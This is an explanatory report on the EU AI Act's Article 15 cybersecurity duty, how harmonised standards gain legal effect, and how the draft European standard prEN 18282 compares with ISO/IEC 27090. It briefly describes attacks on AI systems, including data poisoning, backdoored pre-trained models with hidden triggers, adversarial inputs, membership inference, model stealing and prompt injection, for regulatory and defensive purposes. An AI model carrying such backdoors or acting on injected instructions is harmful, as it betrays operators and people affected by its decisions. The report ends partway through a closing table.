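# ISO/IEC SC 27's AI security standards and the cybersecurity standard for the EU AI Act

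## What Article 15 requires and who writes the standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI systems across the European Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it into use under its own name. A system can count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as remote biometric identification or recruitment. It can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that falls under one of the product laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

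On 14 October 2026 ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 27090, which covers much the same subject as the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It comes from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (SC 27 for short), their joint subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. The standard aims to give organisations information about security threats specific to AI and about ways to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). This can help a provider a good deal, but following the standard does not establish compliance with the AI Act. This is partly because the standard is not a list of requirements matched to Article 15, but mainly because the Act attaches a presumption of compliance to European standards that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 27090 is not one of them.

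### The duty in Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) sets out the cybersecurity duty. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a weakness and so change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. This duty concerns attacks, while Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker. Finck (2025), one of the few legal analyses of these provisions, concludes that both duties require resilience against disruptions of performance.

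It is unclear whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers people with legitimate access. A job applicant may upload a CV to a recruitment tool, but nobody has authorised him to raise his score by hiding text in it. The sensible reading is that "unauthorised" refers to the alteration, not the access, because many attacks arrive through the same input channel that ordinary users use, and the article lists manipulated inputs by name. An employee of the provider who sabotages the training data is harder to describe as a third party.

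Article 15 requires technical solutions for cybersecurity to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but sets no further threshold or test. A tool that marks exams in a single school does not need the same defences as a face-recognition system at a border. The article's second paragraph instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It does not mention cybersecurity, although the words "any other relevant performance metrics" might cover it. A provider therefore cannot tell from the Act alone how much protection is enough, and the main purpose of a technical standard is to specify this.

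The article is more specific about the problems that a provider has to consider. It names five.

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a model's training data. A fraudster with access to a credit-scoring model's training records could add several hundred invented borrowers who share his profile and all repaid their loans. Model poisoning targets pre-trained components, which are models that a provider obtains elsewhere and builds on. A downloaded face-recognition model might contain a hidden trigger that makes it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person on file.

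Adversarial examples, also called model evasion in the Act, are inputs designed to make a trained model err. Faint noise that a radiologist would not notice on a medical scan can lead a diagnostic system to miss a tumour. Confidentiality attacks aim to extract information. Recital 76 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given person's record. If all the records came from patients with one disease, finding that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Another confidentiality attack is model stealing, which ISO27001security, a website about the ISO/IEC 27000 series, describes as theft of the intellectual property in a trained model. A competitor might put many questions to the model and train a copy on the answers.

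Model flaws, the fifth item, differ from the others because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack. For example, a benefits-fraud detector that has learnt to pass every claim under €500 has a flaw, and the attack begins when somebody discovers this and splits a large claim into small ones. The article does not define "model flaws", so it is unclear how much the term covers.

Against these problems the provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The article does not define the verbs either, but data poisoning shows how they can divide the work:

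- The provider prevents poisoning by accepting training data only from sources it has checked.
- It detects poisoning by screening the data for records that do not fit the rest.
- It responds by halting training, or by withdrawing a model already in use.
- It resolves the problem by removing the bad records and training the model again.
- It controls for whatever slips through by limiting the damage, for instance by having a person review unusual decisions. (The draft European standard, prEN 18282, glosses "control" as impact limitation in its part on model poisoning.)

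The article lists five problems and five actions to take against each, but the words "where appropriate" let a provider skip those that make no sense for its system. For example, an expert system that works from hand-written rules has no training data to poison. The list is a minimum because the article requires that the measures "include" these, so a provider cannot ignore a new kind of attack just because the law doesn't name it. Recital 76 also refers to the ordinary software and networks underneath an AI system, which conventional cybersecurity covers.

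### What a cited standard gives a provider

A harmonised standard is a European standard written in response to a standardisation request, a European Commission decision asking the European standards bodies to write standards for a particular law. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system conforming to such a standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission explains, in its answers to common questions about AI Act standards, that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity.

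The presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal publishes the standard's reference, a step called citation. Until then, complying with even a finished harmonised standard has no legal effect. The European Commission stated this position in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how these standards are developed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page, cited standards give a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Each cited standard has an Annex ZA that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. If a cybersecurity standard covered data poisoning but not confidentiality attacks, a provider who applied all of it would still have to show by other means that its system resists confidentiality attacks.

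Harmonised standards are voluntary. Article 43, on conformity assessment, expressly covers providers who have applied none, or only part of one. Such a provider can rely on ISO/IEC 27090, academic research or its own engineering, and its system may still be lawful. But it gives up the presumption of conformity, so it must explain in its technical documentation why its measures are appropriate to the risks, and an authority can disagree without first having to rebut that presumption.

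Every provider is currently in that position for AI-specific cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and describes the rest as still under development.

Without a harmonised standard, providers of remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition systems, which are listed in point 1 of Annex III, may lose the option of assessing their own systems. Under the first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control, which is self-assessment, and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by the authorities. The provider must use a notified body if it has not applied the standard in full,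 or if no harmonised standards exist and the Commission has not supplied common specifications, its own substitute for them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment covers only the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

It is less clear whether a gap in cybersecurity alone would trigger this rule, because the paragraph refers to harmonised standards in general. But the provider must demonstrate compliance with all the requirements for high-risk systems, and it cannot do that using only standards that omit cybersecurity. A cautious provider would assume it needs the outside assessor.

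A similar but clearer rule applies to makers of regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" for high-risk systems, so one missing standard is enough to rule out that option. Providers of the other Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, use internal control whether or not a standard exists, so without one they lose only legal certainty.

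### Who decides what

Four bodies matter here, and their names do not make the division of labour obvious.

SC 27 is the international committee. ISO describes its field as protecting information and information technology, and DIN, the German standards institute, runs its secretariat. It is best known for the ISO/IEC 27001 family of standards on managing information security. The Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have liaison status with it. SC 27 can decide what goes into draft international security standards, but it has no say over their status in EU law.

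CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, set up JTC 21, their joint committee on artificial intelligence, in June 2021. Its experts come from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee to national delegations. The committee's working group 5 handles cybersecurity and drafted prEN 18282. DIN's *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems* page describes the group's task as addressing the standardisation needs specific to AI systems. JTC 21 can decide what text goes to the national members of CEN and CENELEC for comment and approval.

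JTC 13, the CEN and CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and data protection, is the European counterpart of SC 27, but it does not write the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. It can decide the content of European drafts on conventional cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1* shows that one of its working groups is developing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements.

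The European Commission decides which standards to request and, once they exist, whether to cite them, but it cannot write their technical content. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21 who neither vote nor take part in the drafting. In February 2025, however, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

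As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act if certain conditions are met. In the same reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage and preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### When the rules apply

Article 15 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this, partly because standards were late, according to its recitals. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

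Among Annex I products, Article 15 applies directly only to those under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices. The regulation moved machinery to Section B, so the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements for AI in machines into the machinery law, also to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI are cited under that law, those cited under the AI Act will give a presumption of conformity under that law too.

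Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Neither application date depends on whether a standard exists. If the Commission has cited no cybersecurity standard by 2 December 2027, a company that launches a new recruitment tool the next day must still comply with Article 15(5), and will have to argue that it does so from the wording of the article.

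## How an ISO/IEC standard can become a harmonised European one

If the EU took over an international security standard and gave it legal force, providers would not have to argue from the wording of Article 15(5) alone. The EU does this regularly in other fields, in two steps. CEN and CENELEC first adopt the ISO/IEC text as a European standard, and the Commission then cites it. Many texts are adopted but never cited. European drafters can also borrow from an ISO/IEC document while writing their own standard, but this does not make the ISO/IEC document itself a European standard or a cited one.

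### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

CEN's international counterpart is ISO, and CENELEC's is IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology. Each pair has an agreement on sharing work.

ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 and codified it in 2001, to avoid writing the same standard twice. According to CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), the main goal is identical standards in both organisations, and ISO leads joint projects by default. CEN can lead only if a simple majority of the participating ISO members from outside CEN agree, so the European countries cannot take the lead with their own votes alone.

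In a joint project, both organisations open a work item, and the lead committee writes the text. The other committee receives early drafts and can comment. ISO's members then vote on the draft international standard (DIS) while CEN's members vote in a European enquiry. Both votes last 12 weeks. If a final vote is necessary, it also runs in parallel and lasts eight weeks.

CEN can also adopt a text that ISO has already finished. A CEN committee submits a new work item, the members vote on the ISO text in an enquiry, and if they approve it, CEN skips the final vote. CEN prefers to adopt the text unchanged. If it changes the text, it has to explain the changes and give the standard a different number. CEN and ISO report that modified ISO texts make up 0.17% of CEN's standards and unchanged ones 35%. Most of the unchanged texts come from joint projects. CEN published 476 standards under the agreement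 in 2025 and counted only 62 adoptions of finished ISO texts that year.

IEC and CENELEC signed the Frankfurt Agreement on 14 October 2016. It is the third version of an arrangement that also dates from 1991, and it also favours international work but is more automatic. Under CENELEC's *IEC - CENELEC Agreement* (2016), every draft standard that IEC puts to a vote also goes to a vote in CENELEC, without anyone in Europe proposing it, unless CENELEC's technical board has exempted it. If IEC's members approve a text and CENELEC's reject it, IEC still publishes it. CENELEC's technical board may then propose "common modifications", which are changes that apply throughout Europe. CENELEC estimates that close to 80% of its standards are identical to IEC publications or based on them.

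The two votes commit the members to different things. No country has to use an IEC standard, but every CENELEC member must publish a European standard unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

It is unclear whether the Vienna or the Frankfurt agreement governs SC 27, because SC 27 belongs to a committee that ISO and IEC run together and the Frankfurt text does not mention joint committees. The Frankfurt rules would send SC 27's drafts to a European vote automatically, while the Vienna rules require a European committee to open a work item first. In practice, SC 27's texts seem to follow the Vienna pattern. ISO/IEC 27001 went through a separate European adoption after the international text was complete, which would have been unnecessary if the votes had run in parallel. If so, an SC 27 standard becomes European only when a committee such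 as JTC 13 or JTC 21 asks for it.

### ISO/IEC 27001 as an example of identical adoption

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, twice without changing the text.

European adoption of ISO/IEC 27001 took more than three years for the 2013 edition and about a year for the 2022 edition. Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 27001:2017* (2017), an entry in a catalogue of standards, lists the European version of April 2017 as identical to the international text of 2013 and its two later corrections. JTC 13 took over the 2022 revision as EN ISO/IEC 27001:2023, according to the foreword in CEN-CENELEC's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 27001:2023* (2023). For the enquiry step, DIN's catalogue lists a European draft, prEN ISO/IEC 27001:2023, whose content is the finished international text of 2022. The national members could approve or reject that draft, but if they changed it, the European standard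 would no longer be identical to the international one.

National bodies then published the same text under their own labels, with the prefix "SIST" in Slovenia and as DIN EN ISO/IEC 27001 in Germany. The European text also has to be updated when the international one changes. An amended version followed in September 2024 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 27001:2023+A1*, 2024).

None of this gave ISO/IEC 27001 any legal effect under the AI Act. The 2022 text is older than the Act, JTC 13 did not adopt it in response to a request under the Act, and the Commission has not cited it. EN ISO/IEC 27001 is a European standard, and certification to it may be useful evidence of good practice, but it brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

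### From request to citation

A standard that is to have legal effect has to go through a longer process:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse.
2. A technical committee writes a draft, including the Annex ZA that links its clauses to the law.
3. The national members of CEN and CENELEC comment and vote in a public enquiry.
4. The committee revises the text and, unless it can skip this step, puts it to a formal vote.
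5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the legal requirements it aims to cover.
7. If so, the Commission adopts a decision, and the Official Journal publishes the reference.

An ISO text can go through all seven steps. CEN and ISO report that 28.5% of the harmonised standards CEN has offered for citation are identical to ISO standards or based on them. In such joint projects the European committee supplies the Annex ZA, which appears in the drafts but only in the European edition of the published standard. (CENELEC's own documents call this annex ZZ and use "Annex ZA" for a table of references, so the label alone can mislead.)

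Before the final vote, consultants under contract with Ernst & Young check whether the draft complies with EU law and the request. If they find that it does not, the vote stops for up to 12 weeks in both ISO and CEN. The two committees can revise the text, remove its link to EU law, abandon the project or continue separately. A problem with EU law can therefore delay a standard worldwide, which gives ISO members outside Europe a reason to prefer separate projects.

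One standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the process for the AI Act. It sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains those systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a summary site. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

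EN 18286 was a finished European standard without legal effect for the three months between those dates. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) noted at the time that the Commission was expected to publish the reference later that year. If a cybersecurity standard needed the same three months, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by about the end of August 2027 for citation by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements apply. This estimate rests on a single case, and the Commission may well take longer to assess a standard on a more technical subject.

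ISO/IEC 27090, which came out on the day EN 18286 gained legal effect, had not gone through this process.

### The conditions in the Commission's request

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and the final Act differed from the proposal, so the Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025. The new request, C(2025) 3871, also known as M/613, covers ten subjects, and cybersecurity is the eighth.

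Recital 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) allows harmonised standards to build fully or partly on ISO or IEC standards. For the AI Act, however, they should do so only if "compatibility with the purpose and approach of that Regulation can be ensured". This requires consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values and principles.

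Annex II of the request contains the detailed conditions. Several of them are awkward for a text written for a worldwide readership.

The first concerns vocabulary. A harmonised standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. If it defines a term differently without contradicting the Act, its foreword and Annex ZA must point out the difference, and Annex ZA must also state that the Act's definition prevails. Supporting specifications on terminology should build on international vocabulary as far as possible, provided that vocabulary is in line with the Act.

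The definition of risk causes the most trouble. The request, following the Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's general definition is "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are usually those of the organisation using the standard. A bank that applies the ISO definition to a credit-scoring tool might treat a security weakness as a small risk because it would cost the bank little. Under the Act, the bank would also have to count the harm to people who are wrongly refused loans.

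Where applicable, a standard must also contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking compliance. Advice to consider screening training data for poisoned records would not be enough, because a provider could follow it without screening anything. A verifiable clause might require the provider to run a described test, record the result and meet a limit it had set beforehand, with reasons stated. The clause need not demand the newest techniques, because the request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research.

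A normative reference makes another document compulsory for anyone who wants to comply with the standard. A clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements which that other standard addresses, so JTC 21 could not claim to cover those requirements with a one-page European standard that told providers to apply an ISO/IEC text. Under the request, drafters should also avoid chains, in which one standard requires a second and the second requires a third. ISO/IEC standards often come in families that refer to one another, so a committee that uses one may have to copy or rewrite material from several.

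Finally, if a standard covers a requirement only in part, Annex ZA must identify what is missing. The text must also separate the clauses that are necessary for legal compliance from those that are not. An international standard that mixes legal essentials with general business advice would need the two separated before it could meet this condition.

### Deadline, expiry and common specifications

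The request gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025 to deliver all the standards, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. They had two months to update their detailed work programme, which made the update due only about a week before the standards. This was too little time to write the missing standards, so the date makes sense only as an extension for work already under way.

The Commission can still cite a standard that misses its deadline. It cited EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted more than ten months late.

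The expiry date may matter more. The European Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and a harmonised standard is by definition one made in response to a request. The decision does not specify what happens to a draft that is unfinished on that day. The Commission could extend the request or replace it, as it did in 2025, and it would have good reason to, since its law is harder to apply without the standards.

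Late standards can also allow the Commission to adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not have published the reference of a standard covering the requirements, and must not be expected to do so within a reasonable period. For cybersecurity, the missed deadline meets the first condition. The second depends on how long a wait counts as reasonable, and the Commission can plausibly hold off as long as JTC 21 has a draft in progress.

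Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

### Should Europe use the international texts?

The practical case for international texts is strong. A company that sells the same diagnostic system in Germany, Japan and Canada would rather test it against one standard than three. Experts on AI security are scarce, and two committees writing about the same attacks compete for them. Article 40(3) of the AI Act also directs participants in standardisation to help strengthen global cooperation and to take account of existing international standards, as long as these are consistent with the EU's values, fundamental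 rights and interests.

Trade rules also encourage Europe to adopt international standards. CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Frankfurt Agreement* (2017) traces the principle that international standards come before regional ones to the World Trade Organization's code for standards bodies. Standards that differ between countries can keep out foreign products even without tariffs. But the WTO's rules make an exception for international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and CENELEC accepts that Europe may have needs that international work cannot meet.

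The Commission believes that the AI Act is such a case. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, has argued in papers on AI standards that many ISO/IEC standards help organisations manage risks to themselves, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic model leaks information about whose records it was trained on, an organisation free to set its own level of acceptable risk might decide that a repair would cost more than the likely fines and complaints, without counting the harm to patients.

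This objection is convincing for standards on management and risk, where the central question is how much risk to accept and on whose behalf. ISO and IEC published a management system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, but JTC 21 still wrote a separate one, EN 18286, for the Act. The objection is much weaker for technical descriptions of attacks and defences. Poisoned training data and a test that detects it work the same way whether the victim is a bank or its customers, but the two cases differ in how good the result has to be. For cybersecurity, it would therefore make sense to take the techniques from international work and set the thresholds in Europe.

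Speed is not a good argument for either side. JTC 21 missed the Commission's deadline, and waiting for SC 27 would not have helped, because ISO/IEC 27090 came out more than a year after that deadline.

### Who may read a harmonised standard

ISO and IEC sell their standards, and a European edition of an ISO/IEC standard contains the whole text. This became a problem on 5 March 2024, when the Court of Justice of the EU held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law and people must be able to read the law that affects them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of the four standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, partly to protect copyright.

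The Court weakened owners' control over access to standards, though it did not abolish their copyright. In recital 23 of the request, the European Commission refers to the judgment and warns that harmonised standards for the AI Act may be subject to requests for access. If JTC 21 adopted an ISO/IEC standard unchanged and the Commission cited it, anyone could ask the Commission for a text that ISO and IEC sell worldwide. ISO and IEC responded in late 2024 by suing the Commission in the EU's General Court over access to standards containing their material.

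ISO and IEC have not withdrawn from joint work altogether, and in July 2026 CEN and ISO were still teaching committees how to develop harmonised standards together. But the judgment gives ISO and IEC a financial reason to be careful about which texts they allow into EU law, and the Commission has its own reasons to be careful about which texts it accepts. JTC 21 can avoid part of the problem by borrowing methods, since copyright protects the wording of a standard and not the methods it describes. For example, it can require a defence against data poisoning that SC 27 also recommends, provided it writes the clause itself or has permission to copy it.

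## What passed from ISO/IEC 27090 into the European draft

JTC 21 wrote its own clauses for prEN 18282, its draft standard on AI cybersecurity. It took two definitions from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and changed both, and prEN 18282 does not require anyone to apply the ISO/IEC text. JTC 21 also planned to send material to SC 27. Both committees drew on a free guide to AI security from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, so a passage that appears in both documents does not prove that one committee copied the other.

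### ISO/IEC 27090 as published

SC 27's working group 4 began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The standard is meant for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the main clauses cover how ordinary information security applies to AI, how AI systems can be compromised, and how defences interact. Annexes map the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and deal with federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

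The standard covers at least a dozen attacks. They include the poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks that Article 15(5) lists, and also prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that override its operator's. The standard spends about a page on each attack, describing how it works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and does not require organisations to do anything. The 2025 draft had the word "guidance" in its title (ISO/IEC, 2025). The published title omits it, but ISO's abstract still describes the document as guidance.

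ISO27001security also points out that the standard covers only threats that concern the owner of an AI system, not its users or third parties, and that it largely disregards insiders and accidental causes such as design flaws.

SC 27's other AI documents add little that JTC 21 could use for Article 15. ISO/IEC TR 27563, published in 2023, collects security and privacy practices for particular uses of AI, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy, overlaps with Article 15 mainly where an attacker extracts personal data from a model. A newer project, ISO/IEC 26160, adds notes on AI to the Common Criteria, an international method that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products. The project could supply the checkable tests that ISO/IEC 27090 lacks, but ISO/IEC lists it at an early drafting stage, probably too early to help JTC 21.

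### What the European draft contains

DIN sells the full text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) from €149.80. The free sample contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of the clauses that set requirements.

Those headings follow a fixed sequence of steps. The provider sets up a cybersecurity framework with required outcomes and describes the circumstances in which its system will operate. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, works out which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope.

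The European draft takes its structure from the Act, not from SC 27. Its clause on measures follows Article 15(5) almost word for word. The clause has a part for each of the article's five problems, and every part has headings for the same five actions: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A short sixth part covers generative AI. JTC 21 planned to follow the article from the start, since the preliminary work item that CEN (2024) recorded in March 2024 already repeated its wording.

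A three-page Annex ZA links the clauses to the Act. Its contents will determine how far the presumption of conformity extends, but the free sample does not include them.

### Data poisoning in the two texts

Suppose a bank develops its own credit-scoring model, and a fraudster tries to add invented borrowers to the training records. Under prEN 18282 the bank would work through the problem roughly as follows. (The headings are the draft's, and the examples are illustrations.)

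- Under clause 6, on circumstances, it notes that outside brokers supply some of the records.
- Under clauses 7 and 8 it identifies a vulnerability, that nobody checks whether the borrowers exist, and a threat, that someone could exploit this to improve his own score.
- Under clause 9 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- Under clause 10.1 it chooses measures for each of the five actions, such as checking identities before records enter the training data.
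- Under clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", it might plant false records in a copy of the data and see whether its screening finds them.
- Under clause 12 it documents the vulnerability, the threat, the risk, the measures and the test.

With ISO/IEC 27090, the same bank would read roughly one page on poisoning, check an annex for the assets and stages the attack affects, and choose what to do. It might well choose the same defences, but it would not have to test them or keep a record that an authority could inspect.

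It is harder to judge how much the European draft demands. The contents list shows four headings starting on page 37, including clause 11.4 on testing for poisoning, so that clause must take up less than a page. Clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria, is similarly short. Neither has room for detailed test procedures for different kinds of model, so the draft probably requires providers to run a suitable test and leaves most of its design to them.

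### What JTC 21 took from SC 27

The draft names the source of each definition it borrows. Of the first 47 definitions, 13 come from EU law, seven from SC 27 and four from other ISO or ISO/IEC documents. The remaining 23 have no stated source.

Five of the seven terms from SC 27 are general security terms from ISO/IEC 27000:2018, the vocabulary of the ISO/IEC 27001 family: attack, availability, confidentiality, integrity and incident. The other two, data poisoning and model theft, come from the draft international standard (DIS) of ISO/IEC 27090.

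In SC 27's draft, a data poisoning attacker manipulates "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". JTC 21 changed this to "data used to train the model, affecting the AI system's behaviour". The new wording is better English, but it makes the effect on the system's behaviour a result of the manipulation instead of its purpose. Read literally, it covers only poisoning that works, although the draft elsewhere defines an attack as an attempt.

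The definition also covers poisoned data that a system uses while running, such as documents it retrieves to answer a question, whereas Article 15(5) mentions only training data. Under the draft, tampering with the reference library that a benefits office's system consults would count as data poisoning, even if no training data had changed. CEN-CENELEC's list of changes to SC 27's definition does not include this extension, so it probably came from SC 27, and it may be the most useful thing JTC 21 borrowed.

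JTC 21 added that copying a model's parameters is enough to count as model theft. It also added a note that model theft is a confidentiality attack, which links SC 27's term to a category in the Act.

The draft has no normative references. ISO/IEC 27090 appears only as a source, so a provider could comply with the European standard without buying the international one. This also avoids the chains of references that the Commission warns against in its request.

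JTC 21 worked from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 because the final draft came out only in June 2026, a month after the European enquiry opened. If SC 27 changed the two definitions before publication, JTC 21 will have to decide whether to adopt the new wording.

### Influence from Europe, and a shared source

*CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, a page on the British website AI Standards Hub, lists JTC 21's work item JT021030 under the title "Contributions towards ISO/IEC 27090". The title suggests that the project is for sending European material to SC 27, rather than for writing another European standard. prEN 18282 is the preceding work item, JT021029 (DIN, 2026), so JTC 21 may have set up the two projects together, one for its own requirements and the other to influence the international text. There seems to be no public record of what JTC 21 sent or whether SC 27 used it.

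The evidence is better that the two projects shared people and material. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the OWASP AI Exchange, the free guide mentioned above. The company's page about him, *Rob van der Veer*, describes him as an elected co-editor of the AI Act security standard who also works on ISO/IEC 27090. In his February 2024 slides, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, van der Veer (2024) reported that JTC 21 had adopted content from the Exchange verbatim. A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the Exchange's framework had gone into both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European standard.

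Van der Veer is well placed to know this, but he also has an interest in saying it. His message to the board proposed a press campaign about OWASP's success. JTC 21 also had 15 months to revise its text between the February 2025 consultation he described and the public enquiry, so it is unclear how much of the Exchange's wording survived. None of the 47 definitions cites OWASP, but the Exchange can be used without attribution, so some of the 23 definitions without a source may well come from it.

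The common source makes it hard to measure SC 27's influence by comparing the texts. For instance, both documents cover prompt injection, but so did the Exchange in early 2024, and JTC 21 does not credit SC 27 for its definitions of the term. Only the definitions with a source note can be attributed to SC 27 with confidence.

### Would ISO/IEC 27090 meet the Commission's conditions?

ISO/IEC 27090 fails the most important condition, which requires objectively verifiable criteria, because it gives only advice. JTC 21 would have to turn that advice into requirements, since adding a foreword or an annex could not fix the problem. The result would no longer be an identical adoption.

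ISO/IEC 27090 deals with threats that concern a system's owner, so it is also open to the Commission's objection that ISO/IEC texts protect organisations rather than the people affected. It has little on design flaws, although Article 15(5) lists model flaws and the European draft gives them their own part. It also lacks an Annex ZA, which would link its clauses to the legal requirements. This is the easiest defect to fix, because a European edition could add the annex, but the standard's clauses contain no requirements for the annex to link to the legal ones.

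### Does the European draft pass the same test?

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. But the third of the introduction's four principles for applying the document weakens these criteria by allowing a provider to use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

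Such a rule makes sense because defences against adversarial examples work better for some kinds of model than for others, and a standard that prescribed one technique would soon be out of date. The rule is also compatible with objective criteria if the criteria apply to results. For example, a bank that cannot trace the origin of old credit records might screen them statistically instead, and the choice of method would not matter if its model passed the same poisoning test.

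If the alternative does not have to pass the same test, the provider would get the presumption of conformity based on its own explanation. A provider that uses no standard also has to explain its measures but gets no presumption, so Principle 3 would give the first provider a legal advantage without requiring more of it.

Principle 3 is hard to reconcile with the Commission's condition, unless the clauses in the version on sale already require alternative measures to meet the same outcomes and acceptance criteria. If they don't, JTC 21 could add a sentence requiring this. It should also put the rule in a numbered clause, since the introduction to a standard does not normally contain requirements.

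The draft's second weakness is its treatment of risk. It takes its main definition of risk from the AI Act, as the Commission wants, but defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" separately as potential loss or disruption from an incident, adapting a definition in the Cyber Resilience Act. A note based on ISO/IEC 27000 adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization", which brings back the organisation's point of view. The introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a provider could easily read the note as permission to count only its own losses.

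### The two calendars

| Date | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SC 27 begins work | |
| March 2024 | Comments on the committee draft close | CEN lists a preliminary work item |
| November 2024 | | The formal project begins |
| February 2025 | | A working draft goes out for consultation |
| April 2025 | SC 27 issues the DIS | |
| July 2025 | The DIS vote closes | |
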